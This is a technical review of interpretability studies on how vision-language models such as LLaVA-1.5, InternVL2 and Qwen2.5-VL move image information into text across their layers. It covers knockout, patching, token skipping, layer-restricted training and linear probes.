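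Attention knockout tracks only information that moves between positions, but much of the processing happens within each position. Zhang and colleagues also switched off either the attention output or the feed-forward output at the question positions, nine layers at a time, and compared the ten most likely words from each final hidden state before and after. In the first nine layers, removing the feed-forward output reduced the overlap between the two lists by about 90%, and removing the attention output reduced it by about 60%.

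They also gave Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, detailed captions in place of the image. Information again went from the question to the answer position in the middle layers, so LLaVA may have inherited this step from its language model. But unlike the image, the captions also directly affected the answer position in the lower layers.

### Which layers matter in other models

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, to describe 80 photographs. They used GPT-4 to compare the objects in each new description with those in the model's original description, and summarised the match as an F1 score. This score combines the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original with the share of objects in the original that also appear in the new one. Because GPT-4 matches objects imperfectly, even an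 essentially undamaged description scores only about 0.8.

Blocking access to the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed the score. When the team then let text positions attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. This is stronger evidence than a drop in score under knockout, because it shows that access in these layers is enough for a nearly normal description. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20, about half of the model.

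Kaduri and colleagues call both ranges the middle layers, but InternVL2's lies at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.5. That range begins well after the depth at which the first loss appeared in LLaVA-1.5-13B. InternVL2 evidently doesn't need early access to the image if it has access later, at least when describing an image.

*FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2-Vision 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reading text in images, captioning, and answering questions about charts. LLaVA again showed two transfers from image to text. The other two models showed one, which began at the first cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2-Vision and only in the middle layers in Qwen2.5-VL. Llama 3.2-Vision keeps image tokens out of the text sequence, and its text positions can access the image only through extra cross-attention layers at fixed intervals, so its design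 partly determines where the transfer can happen. The double transfer may therefore be more a property of LLaVA models than of vision-language models in general.

Yin and colleagues describe the deeper layers differently, proposing that image tokens pass most of their information to the instruction tokens in the shallow layers and then mainly exchange information with one another. Their first evidence is a saliency score, which estimates how much each attention connection matters to the answer by multiplying its weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, connections from the image to the instruction scored higher in layers 1 to 3, and connections among image tokens scored higher in layers 8 to 16.

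They then blocked each kind of connection in LLaVA-1.5-13B and compared the resulting errors:

$$D_\ell = \log\frac{E_{\text{image–image}}^{\ell}}{E_{\text{image–text}}^{\ell}}$$

*D* was about −0.5 in shallow layers and approached 1.2 in deep ones. With natural logarithms, 1.2 means that blocking the exchange among image tokens did about 3.3 times as much damage. But the ratio doesn't show how large either error was, and both could be negligible.

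An exchange among image tokens can affect the answer only if a text position later attends to those tokens. This is plausible in the middle layers, because the second transfer that Zhang and colleagues found near layer 10 could carry the result to the text. In the last layers, blocking the instruction's attention to the image has little effect, so refined image tokens have hardly any route left to improve the answer.

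### Whether the question is the relay

Kaduri and colleagues tested this route by preventing different text positions from attending to the image at every layer. When the query "describe the image" could attend to the image but the words of the generated description could not, the F1 score was 0.4, about half of the practical maximum. InternVL2 still mentioned a black cat in a white sink, but not the toothpaste beside it. When the words of the description could attend to the image but the query could not, the score was zero, and the model replied that it was unable to describe images.

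The first result shows that the text of the prompt can carry a rough description of the picture by itself. The second is more ambiguous, because a reply that the model can't describe images may mean that it failed to detect the one it received. Kaduri and colleagues count 60 query tokens for a three-word instruction, so the "query" in these experiments probably also includes the fixed text around the user's request.

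To test what information the query tokens contain, they also had InternVL2 process the request for a description, then discarded the image tokens and used the stored query tokens to answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 73.5% for scenes and 72.5% for artworks, but about 47% for counting and for colours, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention restored average accuracy to 96% of its normal level. After a generic request, the query tokens apparently contain the gist of a picture but few of the details that a later question might need.

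Kim and colleagues found a different route when they tested which text tokens needed image information in their object-naming task. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the question tokens hardly needed it. The tokens that did were in the label that introduces the model's reply, "assistant:", whose colon is the answer position. When only three of these tokens could receive image information, the answer kept 97.7% of its score. The meaning of the question reached these tokens before the image information did.

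The 97.7% is relative to a reduced model that kept only the most important heads, which recovered at least 80% of the full score. The experiment also used a single task, with the same question for every image. Zhang and colleagues divide the input into image, question and last position, with no separate category for the reply label, so their results don't show how much information passes through that label.

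*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the label and the question separately. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count objects of a given colour and reply with only the answer. Blocking the question's access to the image reduced accuracy, but blocking the label's or the generated answer's access did not. For counting in this model, the question tokens therefore relay image information to the answer. On synthetic scenes, blocking their access to the image reduced accuracy unless the block began after about layer 44 of 64. On counting questions about real photographs, the limit was about layer 24.

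### Testing the route by exchanging hidden states

Knockout shows what happens when a route is closed, but not which route the model normally uses. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) addressed this with causal patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They ran a model on two images that called for different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image. They then inserted hidden states from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed to match the second image.

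One test replaced the states of all text tokens at every layer, except the special tokens and the token at the answer position, so that the text carried information from one image and the image tokens carried information from the other. An answer that matches the text's image indicates that the information passed through the question, while an answer that matches the image tokens indicates that it went directly to the answer position. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were as follows:

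| Task | Images | Answers that matched the text | Answers that matched the image tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming an object | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Naming an object | Natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relation between two objects | Synthetic | 98% | 2% |
| Relation between two objects | Natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Position of one object | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Position of one object | Natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

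The model passed image information through the question when asked about relations between objects, but not when asked to name an object. When it was asked for the position of a single object, the route depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because the model must first find the object in a cluttered photograph, but not in a synthetic image with a single shape. They report that the main findings also hold for LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and larger Qwen3-VL models.

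When the prompt listed the possible answers, information about an object's identity started to pass through the text, although accuracy hardly changed. This helps explain the results of Zhang and colleagues. Three of their six question types offer two options, and two others require the model to consider more than one object or property. They found direct flow from the image to the answer only for the open question about an object's position.

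Both Kim and colleagues and Salazar and colleagues found that image information largely bypasses the question when a model names an object without being given a list of options. Neo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using knockout in 2024. The apparent conflict between these findings and those of Zhang and colleagues therefore comes mostly from their using different tasks.

In other tasks, image information reaches the final token mainly by relay through the text after the image. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), models judged whether paired images were safe. Blocking the final token's access to all image tokens preserved at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts, even when the block covered every layer. Blocking access for the text after the image preserved only 24% to 56%. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found the same route in Qwen2.5-Omni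 3B, a model that also processes sound. Cutting the question off from video and audio caused large losses in the middle layers, while cutting off the last position caused almost none.

*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) put several questions about one picture into the same prompt and found that tokens from earlier questions passed visual context to later ones, which helped the model attend to the right object.

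The question is therefore one of several relays between the image and the answer. Models tend to use it when they compare objects, count them or choose between listed answers. When they only have to name what is in the picture, information can pass directly from the image tokens to the end of the prompt.

### Long answers

When a model writes a caption or a chain of reasoning, it can use the image at every word, rather than just once as in a one-word answer. Zhang and colleagues' measure fails for these longer texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Saporita and colleagues illustrate this with an answer of 125 tokens, the average length in their chart data. If blocking attention lowers each token's probability by only 5%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.84%.

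They therefore take the *L*-th root, where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100\%$$

Here *p* is the probability of the whole answer in the intact model, and *p̂* is its probability when attention is blocked. In the example, Δ becomes −5%, the loss for a typical token.

With this measure, information also went directly from the image to the last position when the three models wrote captions or read text in images. This direct flow came after most of the transfer from image to text. In LLaVA-1.5-13B it faded in the last layers during captioning, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was strong in the last layers on every dataset. The Qwen result conflicts with the usual account, in which the model finishes the answer in its late layers with little further information from the image.

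Averages over a caption also hide large differences between words. In LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, blocking the flow from image to text lowered the probability of "near" by about 55% and "another" by about 70%, but "of" by only 2.5%. The probability of "food" fell by only 1.3%, apparently because the word usually followed a phrase such as "a plate of", which makes it easy to predict without the image. So a word can describe something visible and still depend very little on the image when the model generates it.

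Kaduri and colleagues examined the objects that the model left out when the words of its description could no longer attend to the image. When the intact model named one of these objects, the image patch that received the most attention in the middle layers was on or right next to the object in almost 73% of cases. This evidence comes from attention weights, but the blocking experiment supports it, since the model omitted these objects when it lost direct access to the image.

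Reasoning in words changes how long the model needs the image. Osaka and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost accuracy when they blocked its access to the image during step-by-step reasoning, even though the question tokens had already had full access. On synthetic scenes, blocking access after 32 generated tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens reduced accuracy only slightly.

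This seems to happen because the model writes down the facts it needs. Blocking access to the image reduced accuracy more before the model had stated the relevant colours than after. Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored image information with that of another scene. Before the model had stated the colours, the swap moved its answers towards the count in the other scene, which is direct evidence that it was still using the image. The swap had less effect afterwards.

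Saporita and colleagues saw something similar with charts. When they supplied the finished chain of reasoning and measured only the final answer, the flow of information from image to text fell sharply in all three models. The text a model generates as it answers had also become a relay for image information.

### Detours, windows and selected questions

The main weakness of knockout is that a model may use another route when one is blocked. Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route in tasks where their patching experiments had shown that the model normally uses it. The models switched to the route through the text and maintained their performance. A small loss under knockout therefore doesn't show that a connection is normally unused. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the answer position to the image had a negligible effect, but this is only weak evidence about whether the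 model uses that connection when nothing is blocked.

Individual heads also compensate for one another. Kim and colleagues disabled one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that, in 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score, so they disabled large random groups of heads instead.

Information can also get around a block through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* stopped the answer position from attending to a question placed after the image, and accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The answer position could still attend to the punctuation and other tokens between it and the question, which had already copied the question's content. For this reason, *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) describes the loss at each layer as the marginal contribution of direct attention, which can be much less than the total information flowing from one position to another.

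A large loss is more informative, because it shows that no other route fully compensated for the block. But it can still overstate how much information normally passes, since the block also raises the remaining attention weights. Patching avoids this problem by leaving the attention connections open and changing only what the tokens contain. The evidence that the question relays image information to the answer in relation questions is strong because knockout shows that the route matters and patching shows that the answer changes with the information in the text tokens.

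The width of the window affects both the size and the apparent position of a loss. Zhang and colleagues repeated their attribute experiment with windows of 1 to 15 layers. The two transfers appeared in the same order, but wider windows produced larger losses and gradually merged the two into one. The 60% and 21% losses were measured with nine-layer windows, so they are not comparable with losses from narrower ones. A loss at layer 10 also doesn't show that the transfer happens there, since the window centered on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14 and any of them may be responsible.

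The choice of questions also limits the results. Zhang and colleagues left out open questions about relations, which LLaVA-1.5-13B answered correctly only 53% of the time, and about categories, where it was right 63% of the time. Saporita and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Salazar and colleagues also restricted their main analyses to correct answers. This makes sense for tracing how a model succeeds, because a wrong answer may have no useful route to trace. But the results then cover questions that are fairly easy for the models. When LLaVA gets a relation question wrong, the processing may fail at a different layer or follow a different route.

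A model can also answer correctly by chance. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 87% of GQA's two-option relation questions correctly. If it picked at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about one in seven of its correct answers would be a lucky guess. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that most of their models answered correctly, but models with the same vision encoder and similar training data may tend to guess the same way.

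## Removing image tokens and training selected layers

Attention knockout blocks the connections between tokens but doesn't alter the tokens themselves. Other researchers intervene on the image tokens directly, by setting them to zero, discarding them or holding them fixed for several layers. Some also retrain a model so that only certain layers can adapt to images. In most of these experiments on LLaVA-1.5, the model can do almost entirely without the image in the first few layers, needs it from about a quarter of the way up, and hardly uses it in the last few. One paper finds a late layer where the model seems to use the image again, but that result is probably a side effect of the method.

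### Setting image tokens to zero

*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* covers seven models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and six benchmarks: VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA, OKVQA, VizWiz and DocVQA. The researchers replaced all the image tokens with zeros at one layer, measured accuracy, and repeated this for other layers.

Replacing image tokens with zeros in the shallow layers sharply reduced performance, which almost collapsed at a few layers that the team calls fusion layers. Beyond layers 18 to 20, zeroing the tokens left accuracy close to normal, and the team concludes that fusion is largely complete by then. But in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and ViP-LLaVA, accuracy dropped again at one deeper layer, such as layer 29. The team calls this a "review" layer and compares it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

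They also compared each layer's attention over the image with the final layer's, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

Here *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ are the shares of attention that the two layers give to image token *j*. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the layers attend to entirely different tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, the distance fell with depth, stayed low for several layers and rose again at layer 29. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, it stayed low after layer 24. The rise means that layer 29 and the last layer attend to different patches, but it doesn't show that layer 29 takes anything useful from the patches it attends to.

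A further experiment made Qwen2.5-VL answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Accuracy was nearly zero before layer 18 and rose clearly afterwards, which the team takes as a sign that the model had not fused the image before that layer. But missing image information can't explain a score near zero, because many answers are easy to guess without the image. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026), seven models run without the image still scored 34% to 40% on GQA and 39% to 43% on VQAv2. The near-zero score more likely means that the hidden state before layer 18 isn't yet in a form that the output matrix can turn into words.

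### Whether layer 29 looks at the image again

The review claim depends on whether the zeros carry forward from the layer where the team inserts them. The description in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* implies that they do, since each layer passes its hidden states to the next and the paper doesn't mention restoring the original vectors. The code would settle this, but the team only promises to release it in the conference abstract.

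If the zeros carry forward, LLaVA cannot restore the image tokens, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to the question. Zeros at layer 24 therefore remove the image from layer 24 and every later layer, including layer 29. If accuracy still holds, the model doesn't need the image at layer 29, and the damage from zeros at layer 29 must have another cause.

The same reasoning applies to every layer. The later the zeros come, the more time the text positions have had to collect information from the image. If lost information were the only source of damage, accuracy *A* would never fall as the zeros moved to a later layer:

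$$A_1 \le A_2 \le \dots \le A_{32}$$

A layer breaks this rule if zeros do more harm there than at an earlier layer. The review layer does, and some of the shallow fusion layers may too, since the team chose them for their unusually large losses.

The most likely alternative explanation is that the model was never trained on a block of zeros. Vicuna's attention module has no constant terms, so a zero vector produces a zero key and a zero value. Every image token then scores exactly 0 for every query, which can be far higher than the score of a patch that would normally get almost no attention. Suppose one text token scores 5 in some head and the other text tokens score so low that their weight is negligible. The 576 zeroed tokens would together take about 80% of the attention and contribute nothing, so the head's output would shrink to about a fifth of its normal size. This may disrupt some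 layers more than others. All four models with a review layer have versions built on Vicuna, so one sensitive layer in Vicuna could explain why they behave alike.

If the software did restore the original vectors after each test, layer 29 might really use the image. But the experiment would then show only that no single layer after layer 20 is indispensable, not that fusion is complete by layer 20. The model could still use the image in all of those layers.

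A cleaner test is to remove the image tokens from the sequence, so that no zeros remain to absorb attention. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA. Discarding all image tokens from layer 26 onwards, which includes layer 29, lowered the score only from 61.95 to 61.91. *LLaVA-Mini* had similarly found that the last layers hardly need them. When Fan and colleagues instead skipped visual processing at layer 26 alone and let later layers use the image again, the score fell further, to 61.40. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction as the review effect. Disturbing one late layer did more harm than permanently removing the image tokens, even though removing them takes away more information.

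I therefore think the review layer is unproven and probably an artefact. The stability after layer 20 is more credible, because the test behind it is demanding if the zeros do persist.

The team also used its analysis to build a method that compares the final layer's attention with an earlier layer's, keeps the image regions where attention changed most, and gives the model those regions along with the original image. This raised LLaVA's average over seven benchmarks from 56.3% to 59.2%. But the method doesn't use the review layer, so the gain isn't evidence that there is one.

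### Skipping the early layers

Palacios and colleagues avoided zeros by copying the image tokens' hidden states forward unchanged over a chosen range of layers. In those layers, they also stopped text positions from attending to the image tokens. After that range, the image tokens were processed normally again. This tests whether the model needs those layers either to process the image or to pass image information to the text.

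They averaged the results over six sets of questions: GQA, VQAv2, MME, SEED-Bench, and MMBench in English and Chinese, with 2,000 examples from each. They scaled the score *s* so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with no access to the image at any layer gets 0:

$$s_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{no image}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{no image}}}$$

This scale is stricter than a plain percentage. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9% on GQA with the image and 39.1% without it, so a scaled score of 0.9 would mean about 59.6%.

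All three models that the paper shows in detail stayed above 0.9 when the first six layers were skipped. Performance fell to the no-image level only when the skipped range covered about half of the network. To find the most important layers, the team then moved a window of five skipped layers through each model.

| Model | Number of layers | Centre of the most harmful window | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
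| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | about 8 | 0.25 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | about 12 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 36 | about 16 | 0.44 |

Windows at the beginning or end of the models did no harm.

These results count against the claim that the language model's first layers are needed for perceptual processing. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 6 can evidently use the output of CLIP and the connector almost unchanged.

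When Palacios and colleagues skipped just a few early layers for text, by contrast, performance on language tasks fell rapidly to nearly random levels. Skipping a small window of layers did little harm only in the second half of the network. They suggest this is partly because early layers assemble fragments of words into whole words and phrases. Image tokens have no word fragments to join, and CLIP has already combined information from neighbouring patches.

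The team also ran an ordinary attention knockout, in which the image tokens develop as usual. In LLaVA, this did about as much damage as skipping at the same depths, so the model seems to process the image and pass it to the text in the same layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, knockout in layers 6 to 12 had no effect, but skipping those layers did great damage. The newer model improves its image tokens in those layers before the text uses them. So at least one language model does have a separate perceptual stage, although it comes after the first six layers and the simpler LLaVA-1.5 shows no sign of it.

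### Why early knockout looked so damaging

Zhang and colleagues found that early knockout cut the answer's probability by roughly 60% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which seems to conflict with the finding that a model can skip its first six layers. Part of the difference comes from what was measured, since the answer's probability can fall sharply without changing the answer or the benchmark score.

The width of the windows also matters, because a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8, where skipping did the most harm in the 7B model. But the 13B model has 40 layers, so the same relative depth there is layer 10. Zhang and colleagues found their second loss at that layer, and it came from patches showing the objects in the question. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about the middle layers, but the first loss still needs explaining.

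Fan and colleagues offer an explanation: in the first layer, the image tokens serve the text as attention sinks, and it hardly matters what they contain. To test this, they devised attention merging. Instead of blocking a text position's attention to the image, they add up its weights on all 576 image tokens and place the whole sum on a single token *k*, chosen at random:

$$w'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{img}} w_{iv} & \text{if } j = k \\ 0 & \text{for every other image token} \end{cases}$$

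Merging leaves the total attention to the image unchanged, but the text can draw on only one patch. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, merging recovered nearly all the performance lost through blocking. The intact model scored 61.95 on GQA.

| Layers | Attention affected | GQA score with blocking | GQA score with merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Text to image | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–2 | Text to image and image to image | 56.08 | 61.96 |
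| 1–7 | Text to image | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 1–7 | Text to image and image to image | 54.63 | 60.78 |

The choice of patch made no meaningful difference. A patch of wall doesn't show whether the door is to the right of the bed, so the text evidently doesn't need such details from these layers. It could still need the gist of the scene, which any single patch may partly carry because CLIP mixes information across patches.

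Further tests narrowed the effect to the first layer. Fan and colleagues averaged scores on four benchmarks across the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the intact models averaged 72.6. Blocking all attention to the image in layer 1 lowered the average to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1, because the system prompt could absorb the attention instead. They attribute the difference to the value vectors of image tokens, which are very unlike those of text in the first layer.

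This fits the knockout results closely. Zhang and colleagues saw their largest losses in windows centred on about layers 0 to 4, which are the nine-layer windows that include the first layer (layer 0). The loss shrank once the window moved past that layer. Much of the first loss therefore probably comes from disturbed attention rather than missing information about the picture. The match is only indirect evidence, because Fan and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not answer probabilities.

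The skipping experiment also blocks attention in the first layer, without merging, and it lowered the scaled score by less than a tenth. The plain block of layers 1 to 7 in *VisiPruner* would lower the GQA score by about a fifth on the same scale. The extra layer or the choice of benchmarks could explain the difference, but either way the loss is much smaller than the 60% figure suggests.

### An abrupt start in the middle layers

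From about layer 9 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain blocking again seriously hurt performance, and merging did not help. In the middle layers, blocking lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 51.73, and merging lowered it further, to 49.42. Having somewhere to put the attention was no longer enough, because the text tokens had to attend to particular patches.

The model needed only a few of the image tokens. In layers 9 to 15, hiding the 10% of image tokens with the most attention reduced the score to 54.09, while hiding the 10% with the least left it at 61.93. In layers 1 and 2, hiding the 10% with the most attention had no effect. Attention weights in the middle layers are therefore a much better guide to what the model uses than those in the first layers.

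Fan and colleagues say that fusion happens "abruptly" in the middle layers, which fairly describes how it begins, but it then continues for many layers. Discarding the image from layer 20 onwards still lowered the GQA score by almost three points. One procedure dropped the image once its remaining tokens had no measurable influence for two layers in a row, which happened at layer 23.9 on average.

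The same pattern appeared when the model wrote longer answers. Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B read the image and question normally, then removed the stored image information from some layers before the model generated its reply. The intact model scored 31.2 on MM-Vet, a benchmark with open-ended answers. Removing the image information from layers 9 to 15 lowered the score to 28.3. Removing it from layers 26 to 32 barely changed the score, at 31.1, and removing it from layers 1 to 8 raised the score to 33.8.

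*VisiPruner* also uses these findings to save computation. It merges attention in the first layer, keeps about ten image tokens in the middle layers and drops the image in later layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this removes 98% of the attention computation involving the image and lowers the average score on seven benchmarks from 63.8 to 61.9. In InternVL2.5-8B, the average falls by 3.1 points and the GQA score by almost five, so the three stages seem to describe that model less well.

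### Comparing a photograph with its caption

The interventions so far concern transfer. Palacios and colleagues also measured whether a photograph and a caption with the same content lead to similar hidden states. They gave each model a question with an image, then the same question with a caption in place of the image, and recorded the hidden state at the answer position after every layer. The prompts came from five datasets, with 1,132 from MMBench and 3,000 from each of the other four.

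Their measure, information imbalance, compares neighbours. For each prompt *i*, it finds the prompt *n*(*i*) whose hidden state is closest when the model sees images. It then ranks all the other prompts by their distance from *i* when the model reads captions, and looks up the rank *r* of *n*(*i*) in that list:

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\,\text{text}}_{\,i,\,n(i)}$$

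If the two sets of hidden states are unrelated, the average rank is about *N*/2 and the imbalance is about 1. If every prompt's nearest neighbour in one set is also its nearest neighbour in the other, every rank is 1 and the imbalance is 2/*N*, which is close to 0. With 3,000 prompts, an average rank of 150 gives an imbalance of 0.1.

Unlike most measures of similarity, the imbalance between two sets of states can differ depending on the direction of comparison. Suppose one set encodes the objects in a scene and their colours, while the other encodes only the objects. Scenes that are close in the first set will also be close in the second, but scenes that are close in the second may be far apart in the first because their colours differ. The imbalance is therefore low from the first set to the second and higher in the other direction.

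Training on images and instructions brought the states from images and captions much closer together, mainly in the middle layers. After training, the alignment was strong in both directions in layers 6 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 of InternVL2-8B and about 16 to 22 of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In later layers, caption states predicted image states better than image states predicted caption states, most clearly in the OneVision model. The model apparently got richer information from captions than from images, perhaps because the language model had learned from text first.

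A low imbalance at the answer position doesn't prove that the model has understood the picture, because both prompts contain the same question. Two prompts about the colour of a bed may be neighbours whatever the photographs show. Comparing the model before and after training reduces this problem, since the questions stayed the same and the alignment still improved.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the team also compared the image tokens with the caption tokens. This avoids the problem, since LLaVA's image tokens cannot reflect the question. They averaged the last 173 of the 576 image tokens and took the mean of the imbalance in both directions. The imbalance between the middle layers for images and the middle layers for captions fell from 0.47 before training to 0.33 after. Between the late layers, it was 0.13 before training and 0.14 after. So training changed the image tokens most in the early and middle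 layers. They resembled text most closely in the late layers, where the model hardly uses them any more, so similarity and transfer peaked at different depths.

### Training only the middle layers

If a language model combines image and text in its middle layers, training those layers alone should be enough to teach it to use images. Palacios and colleagues repeated the second stage of LLaVA's training on the same data, but updated only layers 6 to 16 of the language model, counting from 0. In a second version, they updated all the other layers instead. They trained the connector in both versions. They did the same with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and tested the results on 20 benchmarks.

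| Model | Layers trained | Number of layers trained | Score relative to full training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–16 | 11 | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0–5 and 17–31 | 21 | 93.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 8–25 | 18 | 100.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 0–7 and 26–35 | 18 | 98.0% |

For LLaVA, a third of the layers did better than the other two thirds. These percentages understate the gap because, unlike the scaled scores in the skipping experiments, they include credit for answers that need no image. LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 57.6% on these benchmarks with the image and 27.4% without it.

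Some of the gap in LLaVA may have little to do with vision, because training the outer layers also made the model worse at text. It kept only 91.7% of its performance on six language benchmarks, compared with 99.4% when the middle layers were trained. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 41.9% instead of 60.5%. In the OneVision model, neither version lost any performance on text, and the gap on visual benchmarks was only 2.4 points.

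Comparing benchmarks gives better evidence that vision is involved. Palacios and colleagues estimated how much each benchmark depends on the image by measuring what share of their score four other models lose when the image is removed. InternVL2-8B, for example, loses 74% of its score on the English MMBench but only 23% on ScienceQA. Training the middle layers instead of the outer ones tended to help more on benchmarks that depended more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in both models they trained.

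To keep the number of trained layers equal, they also trained blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths. Blocks in the early-to-middle part of each model worked best. The position of the trained layers therefore matters, though the boundaries at layers 6 and 16 are approximate, and the team chose them generously.

Because Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has separate cross-attention layers, their role could be tested without any training. With only those between layers 10 and 65 switched on, the model kept its full performance (103.5% on average), compared with 39.5% when only those outside that range were on. This test is better evidence of how a finished model works than the training experiments are. Training only layers 6 to 16 shows where LLaVA's weights most need to change, but a layer could be essential for combining image and text without needing any change if it already did the right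 thing for text.

### What a retrained model can do

Skipping, discarding and merging show what an already trained model depends on. A retrained model can learn another way to do the task, so a success like that of *LLaVA-Mini* shows what is possible but doesn't tell us what the original model did.

In *DeepInsert*, Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that the early layers processed only text and the image tokens joined at a later layer. When the image entered the 7B model at layer 4, the average over eight benchmarks was 58.3%, compared with 58.2% for normal training. The average fell to 56.9% for entry at layer 8 and 54.9% for entry at layer 12. In the 13B model, entry at layer 6 barely lowered the score, and entry at layer 8 lowered it by about one point.

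The lack of any loss at layer 4 agrees with the skipping experiments. The decline from layer 8 onwards could mean that fusion normally starts there, but it could also arise because the image tokens passed through fewer layers. Choraria and colleagues applied the same method to LTU, a model that answers questions about sounds and also uses a 7B version of Vicuna. Even when the sound tokens entered at layer 24, LTU's average on five classification tests fell only from 51.4 to 50.1. Vicuna can evidently learn to use another kind of input in its last eight layers, so the language model alone does not determine where fusion must happen. The team suspects that LLaVA is less flexible because it has to process 576 image tokens, whereas LTU has 32 sound tokens.

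One result appears to contradict the middle-layer account. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) let text attend to the image in only one of the last 14 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. After layer 17 (counting from 0), the image tokens pass through a single new layer outside the main network, while the text goes through the next 13 layers alone. The text can attend to the image again in the final layer. Liu and Wu trained only the new layer, which has about 3% as many parameters as the language model. The modified model averaged 66.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 65.7% for the unmodified model, and took 28% less time to process the input.

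The experiment shows that layers 18 to 30 don't need the image, but the title overstates this result because the experiment doesn't show that a single late layer could do all the fusion. Image and text still mix freely in layers 0 to 17, which include all the layers that Palacios and colleagues found most important in this model. The text positions therefore already hold most of the information they need by the time the streams separate.

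Separating the streams earlier is more informative. When Liu and Wu did this after 12 layers instead of 18, the average score fell by only one point, although the POPE score fell by 3.5. Either the first 12 layers had already transferred most of the information, or the final layer supplied what was missing. Allowing fusion in the last two, three or four layers instead of only the last one made almost no difference. Compared with other ways of fine-tuning LLaVA, the model did worst on BLINK, where questions can involve several images, and on the Chinese version of MMBench.

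In the last layer of a 13B version of the modified model, text positions gave 39% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% in the unmodified model. All the original weights were frozen, so the increase must come from the new layer, which learned to produce image tokens that attract more attention in the last layer.

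## Reading the answer position: probes and information measures

Researchers can also study a vision-language model without changing it, by examining the hidden state at the answer position after each layer. Some train linear probes to find the layer at which a fact about the image becomes readable there. Others estimate how much of the model's provisional answer depends on the image, on the question and on the combination of the two. Both methods find stages that resemble the usual account. But two studies place the decisive combination of image and question at the very end of the model, long after the point where LLaVA-1.5 no longer needs its image tokens. Most of this conflict arises because the studies measure different things.

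### What a linear probe can show

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as photographs of dogs with the names of their breeds, and store the hidden state at one position after every layer. For each layer ℓ they then fit a separate classifier, which gives every breed *n* a score:

$$s_n = w_n \cdot h^{\ell} + b_n$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *w*ₙ is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and *b*ₙ is a constant. The probe predicts the breed with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants, not the model. If the probe predicts the breeds in new photographs better than chance, the hidden state contains information about the breed that a weighted sum can extract.

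This doesn't show that the model uses the breed. In text-only models, the information a probe can read doesn't always match what the model does. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), probes identified which type of system prompt 14 models had received with over 85% accuracy at every layer (chance was 21%), although the geometry of the hidden states changed only at particular layers. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) found that a probe could read how prominent a word was from a model's hidden states, but the same model did not report it when asked.

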